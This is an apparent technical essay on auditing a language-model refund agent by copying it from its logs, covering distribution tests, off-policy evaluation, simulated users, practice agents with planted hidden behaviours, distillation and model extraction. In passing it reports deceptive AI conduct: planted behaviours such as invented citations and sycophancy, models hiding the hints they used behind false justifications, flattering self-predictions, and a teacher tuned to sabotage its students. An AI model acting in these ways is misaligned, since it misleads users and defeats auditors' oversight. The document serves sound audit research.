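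No copy is exactly the same as its original, so with enough transcripts either test will reject almost any copy. The size of the difference is therefore more useful to an auditor than the test's verdict. With small samples, the tests can miss differences that matter. *API-TAIL* (2026) adapted both tests to tolerate differences that honest providers introduce, such as another temperature setting. With 200 requests, neither adapted test detected a provider that sent 10% of them to a cheaper model.

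*API-TAIL* proposes a test that adjusts for temperature and then counts the individual replies that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. At the same budget, its power against the main substitute ranged from 33% to 100% across four settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. An auditor could use the same count to pick out transcripts that are very unlikely under the copy, which may come from an unrecorded second version of the agent. Adjusting for temperature would be a mistake in an audit, though, because it could hide that the copy's temperature is too low.

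Other recent tests need query access. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, describes a test that detects changes by sampling a model at its lowest temperature setting. An auditor who has only logs can't sample the model.

### Reweighting the log to predict whole episodes

All the tests so far are open-loop. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would do over whole episodes from a log made by another. It gives more weight to episodes that the copy would be more likely to produce. If π is the original and π̂ the copy, an episode's weight is

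w = Π π̂(aₜ | hₜ) / π(aₜ | hₜ), multiplied over its steps t.

Let Y be 1 if the episode contains a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise. The average of wY over the log estimates how often the copy would produce such an episode. The customers' behaviour cancels out of the ratio because they would respond the same way to the same words from either agent. If the estimate differs from the rate in the log, the copy's errors have changed the outcome.

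Small differences at each step can produce very different episode weights because the probability ratios multiply. If the copy gives each recorded action in one episode 1.1 times the original's probability, that episode's weight after 50 steps is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the ratio in another 50-step episode is 0.9 at every step, its weight is about 0.005. The first episode then counts about 23,000 times as much as the second, so a few episodes can determine the estimate.

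How quickly this happens depends on how closely the copy matches the original. Suppose the original takes the risky action 10% of the time at every step, and the copy 15%. A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of equally weighted episodes is the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. The average squared ratio per step is 0.85²/0.9 + 0.15²/0.1 ≈ 1.028, and it compounds with each step. The 50,000 transcripts would therefore be equivalent to about 12,700 after 50 steps, 210 after 200 steps and less than one after 400.

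Refinements of importance sampling help only in some cases. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weighting each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step doesn't always reduce the variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product of ratios by weighting individual situations by how often each policy visits them. This method is hard to apply to long conversations, where almost no situation comes up twice.

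The formula requires the original's probabilities, which logs rarely contain. If the auditor uses the copy to estimate them, every ratio is 1, so the result is the rate in the log, however bad the copy is. Estimating them with a second model trained on other transcripts avoids this, but *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that badly calibrated estimates of the logging policy (here, the original agent) can make the results highly inaccurate.

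Reweighting also can't account for actions that the original never takes. Suppose the copy has a 1% chance of taking such an action at each of 20 steps. About 18% of the copy's episodes would then include at least one and have no counterpart in the log, so reweighting would miss them. The average weight would be about 0.82 instead of 1, so the auditor could at least tell that something was missing.

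In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on agents that answered questions, shopped online and played text games. They made weaker versions of each agent by replacing some of its actions with random ones, then tried to rank the versions using another agent's log. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Ordinary reweighting had an average rank correlation of −0.61 with the true order, so it tended to rank the versions backwards. A simulator learned from the log reached +0.82.

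A good copy would be much closer to its original than these agents were to the ones that made the logs, so reweighting should fail more slowly. The simulator result is also limited, because five of the six comparisons ranked only five policies each, and a correct ranking doesn't give an auditor the rate of wrongful refunds. Off-policy evaluation is most useful over short stretches. Over five steps, a ratio of 1.1 per step produces a weight of only 1.6.

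### Running the copy in a simulated environment

For longer episodes, the auditor can run the copy in a closed-loop simulation, where a language model plays the customers and a mock database returns the results of tool calls.

The auditor can measure how far the copy drifts from the logged situations without access to the original. For each situation the copy reaches, they find the most similar one in the training log and measure the distance between them. They then do the same for held-out episodes of the original. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) applied this check to a simulated air-hockey robot. The 95th-percentile distance was 16.8 times as large for the copy as for the original. A later copy, trained only on episodes that the original controlled, saved 67.1% of shots. It saved 98.7% after a round of training with corrections from the original,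 which an auditor with only logs can't get.

Simulated customers introduce errors of their own. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer across 165 airline and retail tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. An auditor who used such simulated customers might never see how the agent handles an angry or confused customer.

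The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulated customers were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so they could distort a comparison between groups of customers.

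The log contains real customers' messages, so an auditor can check the simulated customers against it. The auditor can use the same held-out tests, but with the simulator predicting the customer's next message. Repeating the audit with several simulators also helps. If the rate of wrongful refunds changes a lot between them, it depends too much on the simulator to support a finding about the original agent.

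### Passing one test doesn't mean passing another

*Auditability Is Not One Property* splits an agent's auditability into six properties and tests each separately. The table shows the results for CartPole, a pole-balancing task like the one Bratko's student learned. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, up to 500.

| Property | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | The record is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed |
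| Lossless coding | The compressed record can be restored exactly | Passed |
| Rule coverage | Rules extracted from the logs apply to the situations that arise | Combined rules covered 98.3% of steps |
| Behavioural agreement | Two agents act alike in new situations | 51.4% |
| Composition quality | A policy built from several agents' rules performs well | Scored 206, while four of the eight agents scored 500 |
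| Value-model reliability | Learned estimates of future reward are accurate | Failed |

The agreement figure comes from two agents trained separately on the same task. Each rule links a coarse description of the situation to an action. The agents' sets of rules had an overlap of 0.58 (shared rules divided by all distinct rules across both sets), and whenever both had a rule for the same situation, the actions matched. Yet in 10,000 new situations, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Guessing each agent's more common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

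This result comes from one pair of agents with two possible actions, and neither agent was a copy of the other. The rules also divided each of the four measurements of the cart and pole into only four ranges, so two agents could share a rule and still act differently in situations that the rule covers.

The difference between sampling actions and always taking the most probable one also mattered in the study. In a second task, its combined rules came from sampled actions, but the agents they were meant to describe always took their most probable action. Choosing among conflicting rules by confidence then did worse than choosing at random (−443 against −187). When the rules came from most-probable actions instead, choosing by confidence did better than choosing at random (−142 against −234). An auditor should therefore find out how the original selects its actions and run the copy the same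 way.

### Calibrating the audit on practice agents

None of these tests shows how often an audit by copy reaches the right conclusion. To estimate that, an auditor can rehearse the whole procedure on agents whose faults are known:

1. Train a set of practice agents, some with a planted fault and some without. Apart from the fault, each faulty agent and its clean partner should have the same training.
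2. Confirm that the faulty agents show the fault and the clean ones don't.
3. Run each agent on realistic customers to produce a log of the same size as the real one, with the same information missing.
4. Give the logs to people who don't know which agents are faulty. They train a copy from each log and audit it.
5. Count how many faults they find and how many clean agents they wrongly accuse.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models that can serve as practice agents, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users' mistakes. Step 2 is still necessary because a practice agent may not have the intended fault, in which case failing to find it isn't a mistake. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models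 and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did.

Testing a clean model alongside each faulty one matters just as much. In a separate experiment, Kane and colleagues built five such pairs and tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal a hidden behaviour. The clean models' answers seemed to reveal it about as often as the faulty models' answers did. Without the clean models for comparison, an auditor might have counted the faulty models' answers as detections.

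Suppose the auditor rehearses on 30 faulty and 30 clean agents, finds 18 of the faults and wrongly flags three clean agents. The detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. If the auditor initially thought there was a 20% chance that the refund agent had such a fault, an alarm raises that chance to 60%, and a clean result lowers it only to 10%. The small number of practice agents makes these estimates uncertain. Three false alarms in 30 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 27%, so the chance of a fault after an alarm could be from about 36% to 88%.

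The detection rates also apply only to faults like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated auditor, which could question the models directly, identified the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs when it used its best tool and had up to ten guesses per run. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on one set of models, trained on documents describing their behaviour, but the tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations. An auditor should therefore plant faults in several ways, vary how often they appear in the logs and report the detection rate for each kind separately.

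## How closely can language-model agents be copied from their transcripts?

ALVINN's network could do nothing useful before Pomerleau trained it, whereas a copy of the refund agent would start from a base model that already writes fluent English and can discuss refunds. Without those abilities, 50,000 transcripts would be far too few. But they also make the copy harder to judge, because the base model would have made some of the same correct predictions without the transcripts. The auditor should test both the base model and the copy on the same held-out conversations, and attribute only the copy's improvement over the base model to training on the transcripts.

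The log also holds less information than it seems to. Suppose that, at the moment of decision, the agent gives a 90% probability to paying, 9.9% to calling in a human and 0.1% to opening another customer's file. The transcript records only what it did. If each action is a single token, a training step changes the copy's score for token v in proportion to

1[v = a] − π̂(v | h),

where a is the recorded token, 1[v = a] is 1 for that token and 0 for every other, and π̂ is the copy's own probability. The original's probabilities don't appear. If the agent paid, training lowers the copy's scores for the other two actions by amounts that depend only on the copy, even though the original was 99 times likelier to take one than the other. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, derive the same loss of information for a related objective. A student trained on output probabilities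 would get all three numbers from this one moment, whereas a copy trained on text has to infer them from many similar conversations.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and providers often withhold it, so the log may be missing the longest part of the work.

### Early imitations of ChatGPT

By early 2023, several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good. Vicuna's developers reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators. Their base models had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, and their largest training set had 150 million tokens. Most of that set came from conversations that users had posted online, so it was the kind of log an auditor would use.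 The refund auditor would have about as much text if the transcripts averaged 3,000 tokens.

In a blind comparison, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitator did less well against ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
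|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Users' conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the models worse at factual questions, while training on a small set of relevant examples made them better. This suggests that an auditor should count the transcripts that cover the audited decision before considering the size of the whole log.

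Gudibande and colleagues also directly measured how closely the imitator matched ChatGPT's style. They compared the imitator's answers with ChatGPT's, then compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first. ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next, so the second comparison gives a rough ceiling for the first.

| Measure | Base LLaMA model | Imitator | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
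| Uses a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitator closed 97% of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on lists and 77% on word overlap. Word overlap was the lowest of the four measures, perhaps because it depends partly on what an answer is about. An auditor who compares a few dozen of the copy's replies with real ones is in the same position as the crowd workers, and could easily approve a copy that sounds right but makes the wrong decisions.

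Gudibande and colleagues also warn that when the original knows more than the copy, training the copy to repeat answers it has no basis for can teach it to guess. If the refund agent correctly quotes warranty clauses that the copy's base model has never encountered, the copy may learn that good replies contain clause numbers, and start inventing them. The auditor would then wrongly accuse the original of inventing citations.

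The 2023 base models were weak by today's standards, which matters more to the result than its date. Adding imitation data barely improved the imitators' scores on broad benchmarks, while using a larger base model steadily improved them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that someone with an equally capable base model could easily mimic another model's persona and behaviour. This is encouraging for an auditor who has such a base model, although Gudibande and colleagues didn't test equally capable models.

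### When the copy's model is weaker than the original

Zhan, Jing and colleagues measured how much small models differ from larger ones in the same family before any copying. The small model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each token. The table gives the average reverse KL divergence per token for three of the seven tasks.

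| Small model | Larger model | Maths | Knowledge questions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.117 | 0.571 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.145 | 0.719 | 1.087 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.208 | 0.762 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.206 | 0.581 | 0.570 |

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was further from the 27-billion model than from the 12-billion one, but the small Qwen model was no further from the largest Qwen model than from the 8-billion one. The difference in size is therefore only a rough guide to the gap between two models.

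The models agreed most on maths. Zhan, Jing and colleagues explain that most tokens in a mathematical solution are almost determined by the preceding text, and that the models differ mainly at a few points where the reasoning could go either way. A refund conversation is probably similar, with one or two real decisions surrounded by a lot of predictable politeness, so an auditor should score the decisions separately.

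If the copy's model can't represent the original's policy, the training objective affects how the copy fails. Suppose the refund agent pays half of the claims of a certain kind and writes "paid" in the case file, and refuses the other half and writes "refused". Suppose the copy is too weak to connect the note with the earlier decision. Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a copy for giving a low probability to anything the original did. The best copy by this measure pays half the time and, independently, writes "paid" half the time. Half of its case notes are false, although the original never wrote a false one.

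Minimising the reverse KL divergence would instead penalise the copy for doing things the original wouldn't. The best copy would follow one of the two patterns and drop the other, so its notes would be true, but the auditor might never see a refusal. Logs alone aren't enough for this training, because it needs the original's probabilities for text that the copy writes. Any modern model can connect two neighbouring steps, but a copy is more likely to miss a connection that runs across a long conversation or depends on knowledge it lacks.

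A weaker model may also lose rare behaviours. *RL backlog*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, speculates that large models may hold more of these behaviours after pretraining and that small models may suppress them. This would matter to an auditor looking for rare faults, who can test the guess by making copies of several sizes and comparing how often each shows the fault.

A provider could even widen the gap on purpose. Zhan, Jing and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to maximise

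E[R − β D(teacher ‖ its earlier self) + η D(teacher ‖ student)],

where R is a reward for doing the task, D is the KL divergence, β is a positive number that keeps the teacher close to its earlier self, and the student term can use a stand-in for the real student. When η was negative, the teacher moved closer to the student, and the students distilled from it did better than with standard methods. When η was positive, the teacher still did its own tasks well, but its students collapsed. An auditor who copied an agent treated this way could end up with a broken copy of a system that works, and if they took its failures for the original's, every one of their findings would be wrong.

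### What the missing reasoning is worth

Developers have got much more out of imitation since 2023, often by training student models on a teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) calls distillation a ubiquitous part of building reasoning models today. Agents can also learn from recorded runs. Li and colleagues trained small clones on a larger coding agent's successful runs, and the clones solved about 23% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

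When a log omits the agent's reasoning but includes all the information the agent had, a copy can in principle learn to predict the action directly from that information. In practice, the original may have used thousands of tokens to work out an action, and the copy must either produce that action immediately or write its own reasoning. That reasoning would come from the copy's base model, and only the final action in the log could be used to correct it.

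OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) compares copying a model with and without access to its exact reasoning. Two students, starting from the same pretrained model, learned from an Astra-class OpenAI model working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student was trained on what users can normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its tool use. The other was also trained on the exact reasoning. Both then had a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

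The table gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests at the highest computation limit, about 520,000 tokens of weighted output. The figures appear in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Test | Stage | Visible outputs | Exact reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After imitation | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
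| SEC-bench Pro | After imitation | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The rows for imitation alone are the relevant ones for an audit, because reinforcement learning rewards the student for being right, and an auditor wants to keep the original's mistakes. After imitation alone, the student without the exact reasoning scored about two-thirds as much as the student with it on ExploitBench, but only about a ninth as much on SEC-bench Pro. The loss evidently depends a lot on the task. Many ordinary logs would contain even less information, because they lack the summaries too.

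Training on the exact reasoning didn't always help, though. After reinforcement learning, when the students could use only about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on visible outputs scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%. The Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO, in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, reports that at this stage the student trained on the exact reasoning led only at the largest budget. It may have learned to reason at length and then run out of tokens. An auditor who has the original's reasoning should give the copy as many tokens to reason with as the original had.

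These scores measure ability rather than how closely a copy matches the original, so they show only that reasoning traces contain a lot of information that visible outputs lack. The missing reasoning probably matters much less for routine refund decisions than it did on these tests, because the relevant facts are in the conversation and the rule is short.

Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can leave out what caused an action. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The magazine also cites Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A copy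 trained on such text might pick up the hint's influence even though a person reading the reasoning would miss it. Or it might learn the invented justification and ignore the hint.

### Copying on an industrial scale

Competitors have made the largest known attempts to copy language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The refund auditor's 50,000 transcripts are a much smaller sample, even if each contains several exchanges.

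Later reports describe collections that look more like an auditor's log, because customers chose the requests, as they do in the refund transcripts. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). The customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's own model, Kimi, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). By Anthropic's account, Moonshot kept some of these dialogues and trained a reasoning model on them. In July, Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

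A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay for an American model's answer to a hard problem once, store it and train on it repeatedly. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* summarises the Reuters investigation, which is based on more than 300 Chinese documents. The collections of answers don't have to be huge. In a 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model further.

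This is good evidence that recorded outputs are valuable for training, but weak evidence that training on them produces faithful copies. The companies wanted to make their own models more capable. Anthropic reports that the campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company trying to learn how the old model behaved would have had no reason to switch. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, also notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

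The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, defines distillation in terms of replicating a model's knowledge and capabilities. The forum's member companies also complain that their safeguards don't carry over to the copies. Missing safeguards would be a serious defect in an audit copy, because refusals are part of what the auditor wants to study.

But safeguards can carry over if the training data includes examples of them. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. A log of coding tasks contains few refusals, so it gives a student model few examples of how to refuse.

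*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) gives a clear example of student models gaining ability from a teacher without picking up the rest of its behaviour. The authors work at CTGT, a company that sells AI models for finance. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. Students trained on its outputs got better at financial reasoning but censored no more than the American base model did before training. A model trained on its own outputs reached the same finance score as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model, so the improvement wasn't evidence that a student had become more like its teacher.

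An auditor who built a copy from the same kind of data and asked it about Chinese politics would have concluded that DeepSeek's model does not censor its answers. The result covers only one trait and one subject area, so it doesn't rule out other traits passing to a student model unnoticed.

### Can one model predict another from its record?

A more direct test of fidelity is whether a model trained on records of another model's behaviour can predict what that model will do next. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran a test like this to find out whether language models can introspect. They asked a model to predict something about its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether its answer would be an even number or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They then gave it the prompt and checked the prediction.

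Binder and colleagues trained two models on a record of the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples, and tested how well each predicted that behaviour on new sets of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The researchers concluded that a model has *privileged access* to facts about itself that its record doesn't contain.

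GPT-4o was in roughly the auditor's position here, since it had learned from a record of another model and had to predict that model's behaviour in situations the record didn't cover. But the setting was narrow. GPT-4o answered questions about the target instead of acting in its place, it couldn't reason step by step first, and some questions were about trivia such as the second character of a reply. Even after training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with an average accuracy of only 49.4%, up from 32.6%. The models also failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write.

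Other researchers later disputed this explanation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than this similarity would explain. This reading is more hopeful for an auditor, because it means a well-chosen base model could close much of the gap.

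*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a task close to the auditor's what-if questions. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how each would behave if a prompt changed. Each model also trained on the same kind of data about the other, and predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This shows that a model from a different family can learn to predict how a target would respond to prompt changes if it has the right data. Here, though, the data came from experiments on the target, which an auditor with only logs can't run.

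*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested how much a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its other behaviour, compared with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which produce no separate reasoning they could have drawn on. An auditor should therefore keep any explanations in the original agent's transcripts rather than replace them with another model's.

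Interviewing a model is a poor way to find out what it does, whichever account of privileged access is right. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking in the first person also made the predictions more flattering. Fine-tuning a model on its own record could teach it narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted, and the gains didn't carry over broadly. An auditor should put the copy in the situation and watch what it does rather than ask it what the refund agent would do.

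The similarity result also suggests that the copy should start from the original's base model if that model is known and available, and otherwise from a close relative, even if an unrelated model scores higher on benchmarks. If the base model is unknown, the auditor can train copies from several models and see which copy best predicts the held-out decisions. That comparison has to use the log-probability of each whole reply or decision, because models divide text into tokens differently and their per-token averages aren't comparable.

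### Agreement on tool calls

An agent helps or harms mostly through its tool calls, which are easier to compare than prose. A call has a tool name and arguments, such as an order number or a sum of money. The auditor can count separately how often the copy picks the recorded tool and how often it also uses the same arguments. Two calls that are written differently may do the same thing, so the auditor should compare their effects where possible.

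A copy can have a high overall agreement rate even if it reproduces the most important decisions poorly. Suppose each refund conversation has nine calls, of which eight are routine lookups and one pays or refuses the refund. A copy that gets every lookup right but chooses at random between paying and refusing would agree with the original on about 94% of calls. The auditor should report agreement on payments and refusals separately from agreement on lookups.

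A copy's agreement with the original should be judged against how often the original agrees with itself, as Gudibande and colleagues did by using a second ChatGPT answer for comparison. Logs rarely contain two runs of the same request, but they may contain pairs of nearly identical requests. If a copy agrees with the original more often than the original agrees with itself across those pairs, the copy is probably sticking to the most common action.

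## How much more can a copy learn when its maker can question the original?

Suppose the refund agent pays any claim below a fixed limit and passes larger ones to a human, and the auditor knows only that the limit is between $0 and $1,000. An auditor who can query the agent can first claim $500, then $750 if the agent pays or $250 if it doesn't. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries narrow it to just under a dollar, less than a thousandth of the original range.

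An auditor with only logs has to wait for customers to make claims close to the limit. The best estimate of the limit is halfway between the largest claim the agent paid and the smallest one it passed on. If claims fall evenly across the range, the log needs about 1,500 of them for this estimate to have a 95% chance of being within a dollar of the limit. As *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the number of random records needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, while the number of chosen queries needed grows only with log(1/ε). According to *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen queries do as well as m random records for this kind of problem, so 17 queries would locate the limit as precisely as all 50,000 transcripts.

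Choosing the input also helps with requests that customers rarely make. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a claim for a dead relative, collecting 100 examples takes about a million transcripts. An auditor who can query the agent can write 100 such claims and estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often the agent pays them. But choosing the input doesn't help with a fault that affects one in 100,000 ordinary claims at random. The auditor would still need about 300,000 queries to be fairly sure of seeing it.

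### Why the advantage shrinks

Halving the range works only if every answer is right. Suppose the agent departs from its own rule 5% of the time. The chance that all ten answers are right is then about 60%, and a wrong answer at $500 permanently confines the search to the wrong half. *Active Learning* (2020) warns that this kind of search works poorly with even slight noise. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of ten right answers to about 99% and still takes only 50 queries. The auditor needs many more queries if the agent becomes gradually less likely to pay as claims get larger. At an amount where the agent pays 51% of the time, the auditor needs almost 7,000 repeats for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right.

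Choosing queries also helps less when the agent's rule is more complicated. Suppose a bug makes the agent refuse claims between $640 and $641, well below its limit. The answers at $500 and $750 don't reveal this, so the auditor has to try amounts a dollar apart, which takes about 1,000 queries. Random records would need about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of including one in that range, so choosing the queries reduces the number needed by a factor of three rather than a hundred.

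*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a general condition for answers without noise. In the worst case, chosen queries have a growing advantage over random records only if there is a maximum size for a certain kind of input set. In such a set, for each input, the class of possible models includes one that breaks a given rule on that input but follows it on the others. The largest such set has two inputs if each model applies a single limit to an amount, but the sets can be any size if the models can single out any narrow range of amounts. A large neural network can make exceptions almost anywhere, so the theory guarantees very little advantage to an auditor copying one. According to *Active Learning*, the exponential advantage also usually disappears when no model in the copier's class matches the original.

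The source of the queries can matter more than the strategy for choosing them. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) copied an image classifier that labeled 95.5% of test images correctly. A copy trained on the original's answers to a tenth of the original's training images labeled 79.2% correctly, and one trained on its answers to half of them labeled 92.1% correctly. Adding images from other sources improved results by up to 50% for a copier who started with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one who started with half. A method that generated all its own queries needed 20 million.

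Logs therefore stay useful after an auditor gets query access, because they show what real requests look like. The refund auditor can alter real conversations and send them to the agent. One finding from Shafran and colleagues doesn't carry over to audits, though. Correct labels trained their copies about as well as the original's answers did, but the researchers measured how well the copies did the task. An auditor can't replace the agent's answers with correct ones, because that would remove the agent's mistakes from the training data.

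### What model extraction has recovered

Research on copying models through queries began with simple models, which copiers could recover completely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a machine-learning company. One common type, logistic regression, gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability p. The formula can be rearranged as

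ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β.

The left-hand side is called the *log-odds*. A copier who sees p and knows the inputs x gets one linear equation from each query, and d + 1 equations are enough to solve for the d weights and the constant β. If the refund decision were a logistic regression on 20 inputs, 21 queries would recover the whole policy. Tramèr and colleagues used between 278 and 4,013 queries to copy each model on the commercial services, including some decision trees. Their copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

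The queries for logistic regression could be random, so most of the gain came from seeing exact probabilities. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the yes-or-no answers, their best exact method for linear models needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations required. Another method repeatedly trained a copy and queried the inputs the copy was least certain about. It needed 827 queries on average to match the original on more than 99% of inputs, and did better than training on random queries.

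Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished fidelity from task performance, which they call accuracy. Their copy of a house-number digit classifier needed only 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled images to reach 95.8% accuracy on test images, compared with 97.4% for the original.

Fidelity was harder to achieve. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the original's training images and exact training settings, so the copy could differ only by chance. Training a neural network involves random starting weights, a random order of examples, and tiny variations from the hardware. The table shows how often the models agreed.

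| Inputs | Different random choices | Same starting weights and data order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to mislead the original | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The original was right on about 90% of the ordinary images. Agreement was highest on typical examples of each category and fell sharply on strange inputs. This was one small image task, so the percentages won't carry over to other models, but the pattern matters to an auditor who wants to ask about unusual requests, because a copy's answers there may depend on chance in its own training even when the copier had everything else right. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still cites 93.4% as the ceiling from that experiment, and notes findings that knowing the original's architecture raises fidelity.

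Jagielski and colleagues got much closer by calculating the weights instead of training a copy. In the networks they targeted, the output changes linearly with the input until a hidden unit switches on or off, and the change in slope at that point reveals the unit's weights. With about 600,000 queries, they recovered a network with 50,000 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For a network twice as large, the copy disagreed on two images. But the method needed the network's raw outputs to very high precision and worked only for networks with a single hidden layer.

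They also proved that some networks are practically impossible to recover. A network with 30 hidden units and ten inputs, each with 256 possible values, can output zero for every combination of input values except one. There are about 10²⁴ combinations, and in the worst case the copier has to try them all. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, there is also no efficient general way to check that two networks always behave alike, even with the weights of both. So a copy that matches the original on every query an auditor makes may still be missing some of its behaviour.

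### Copying reinforcement-learning agents

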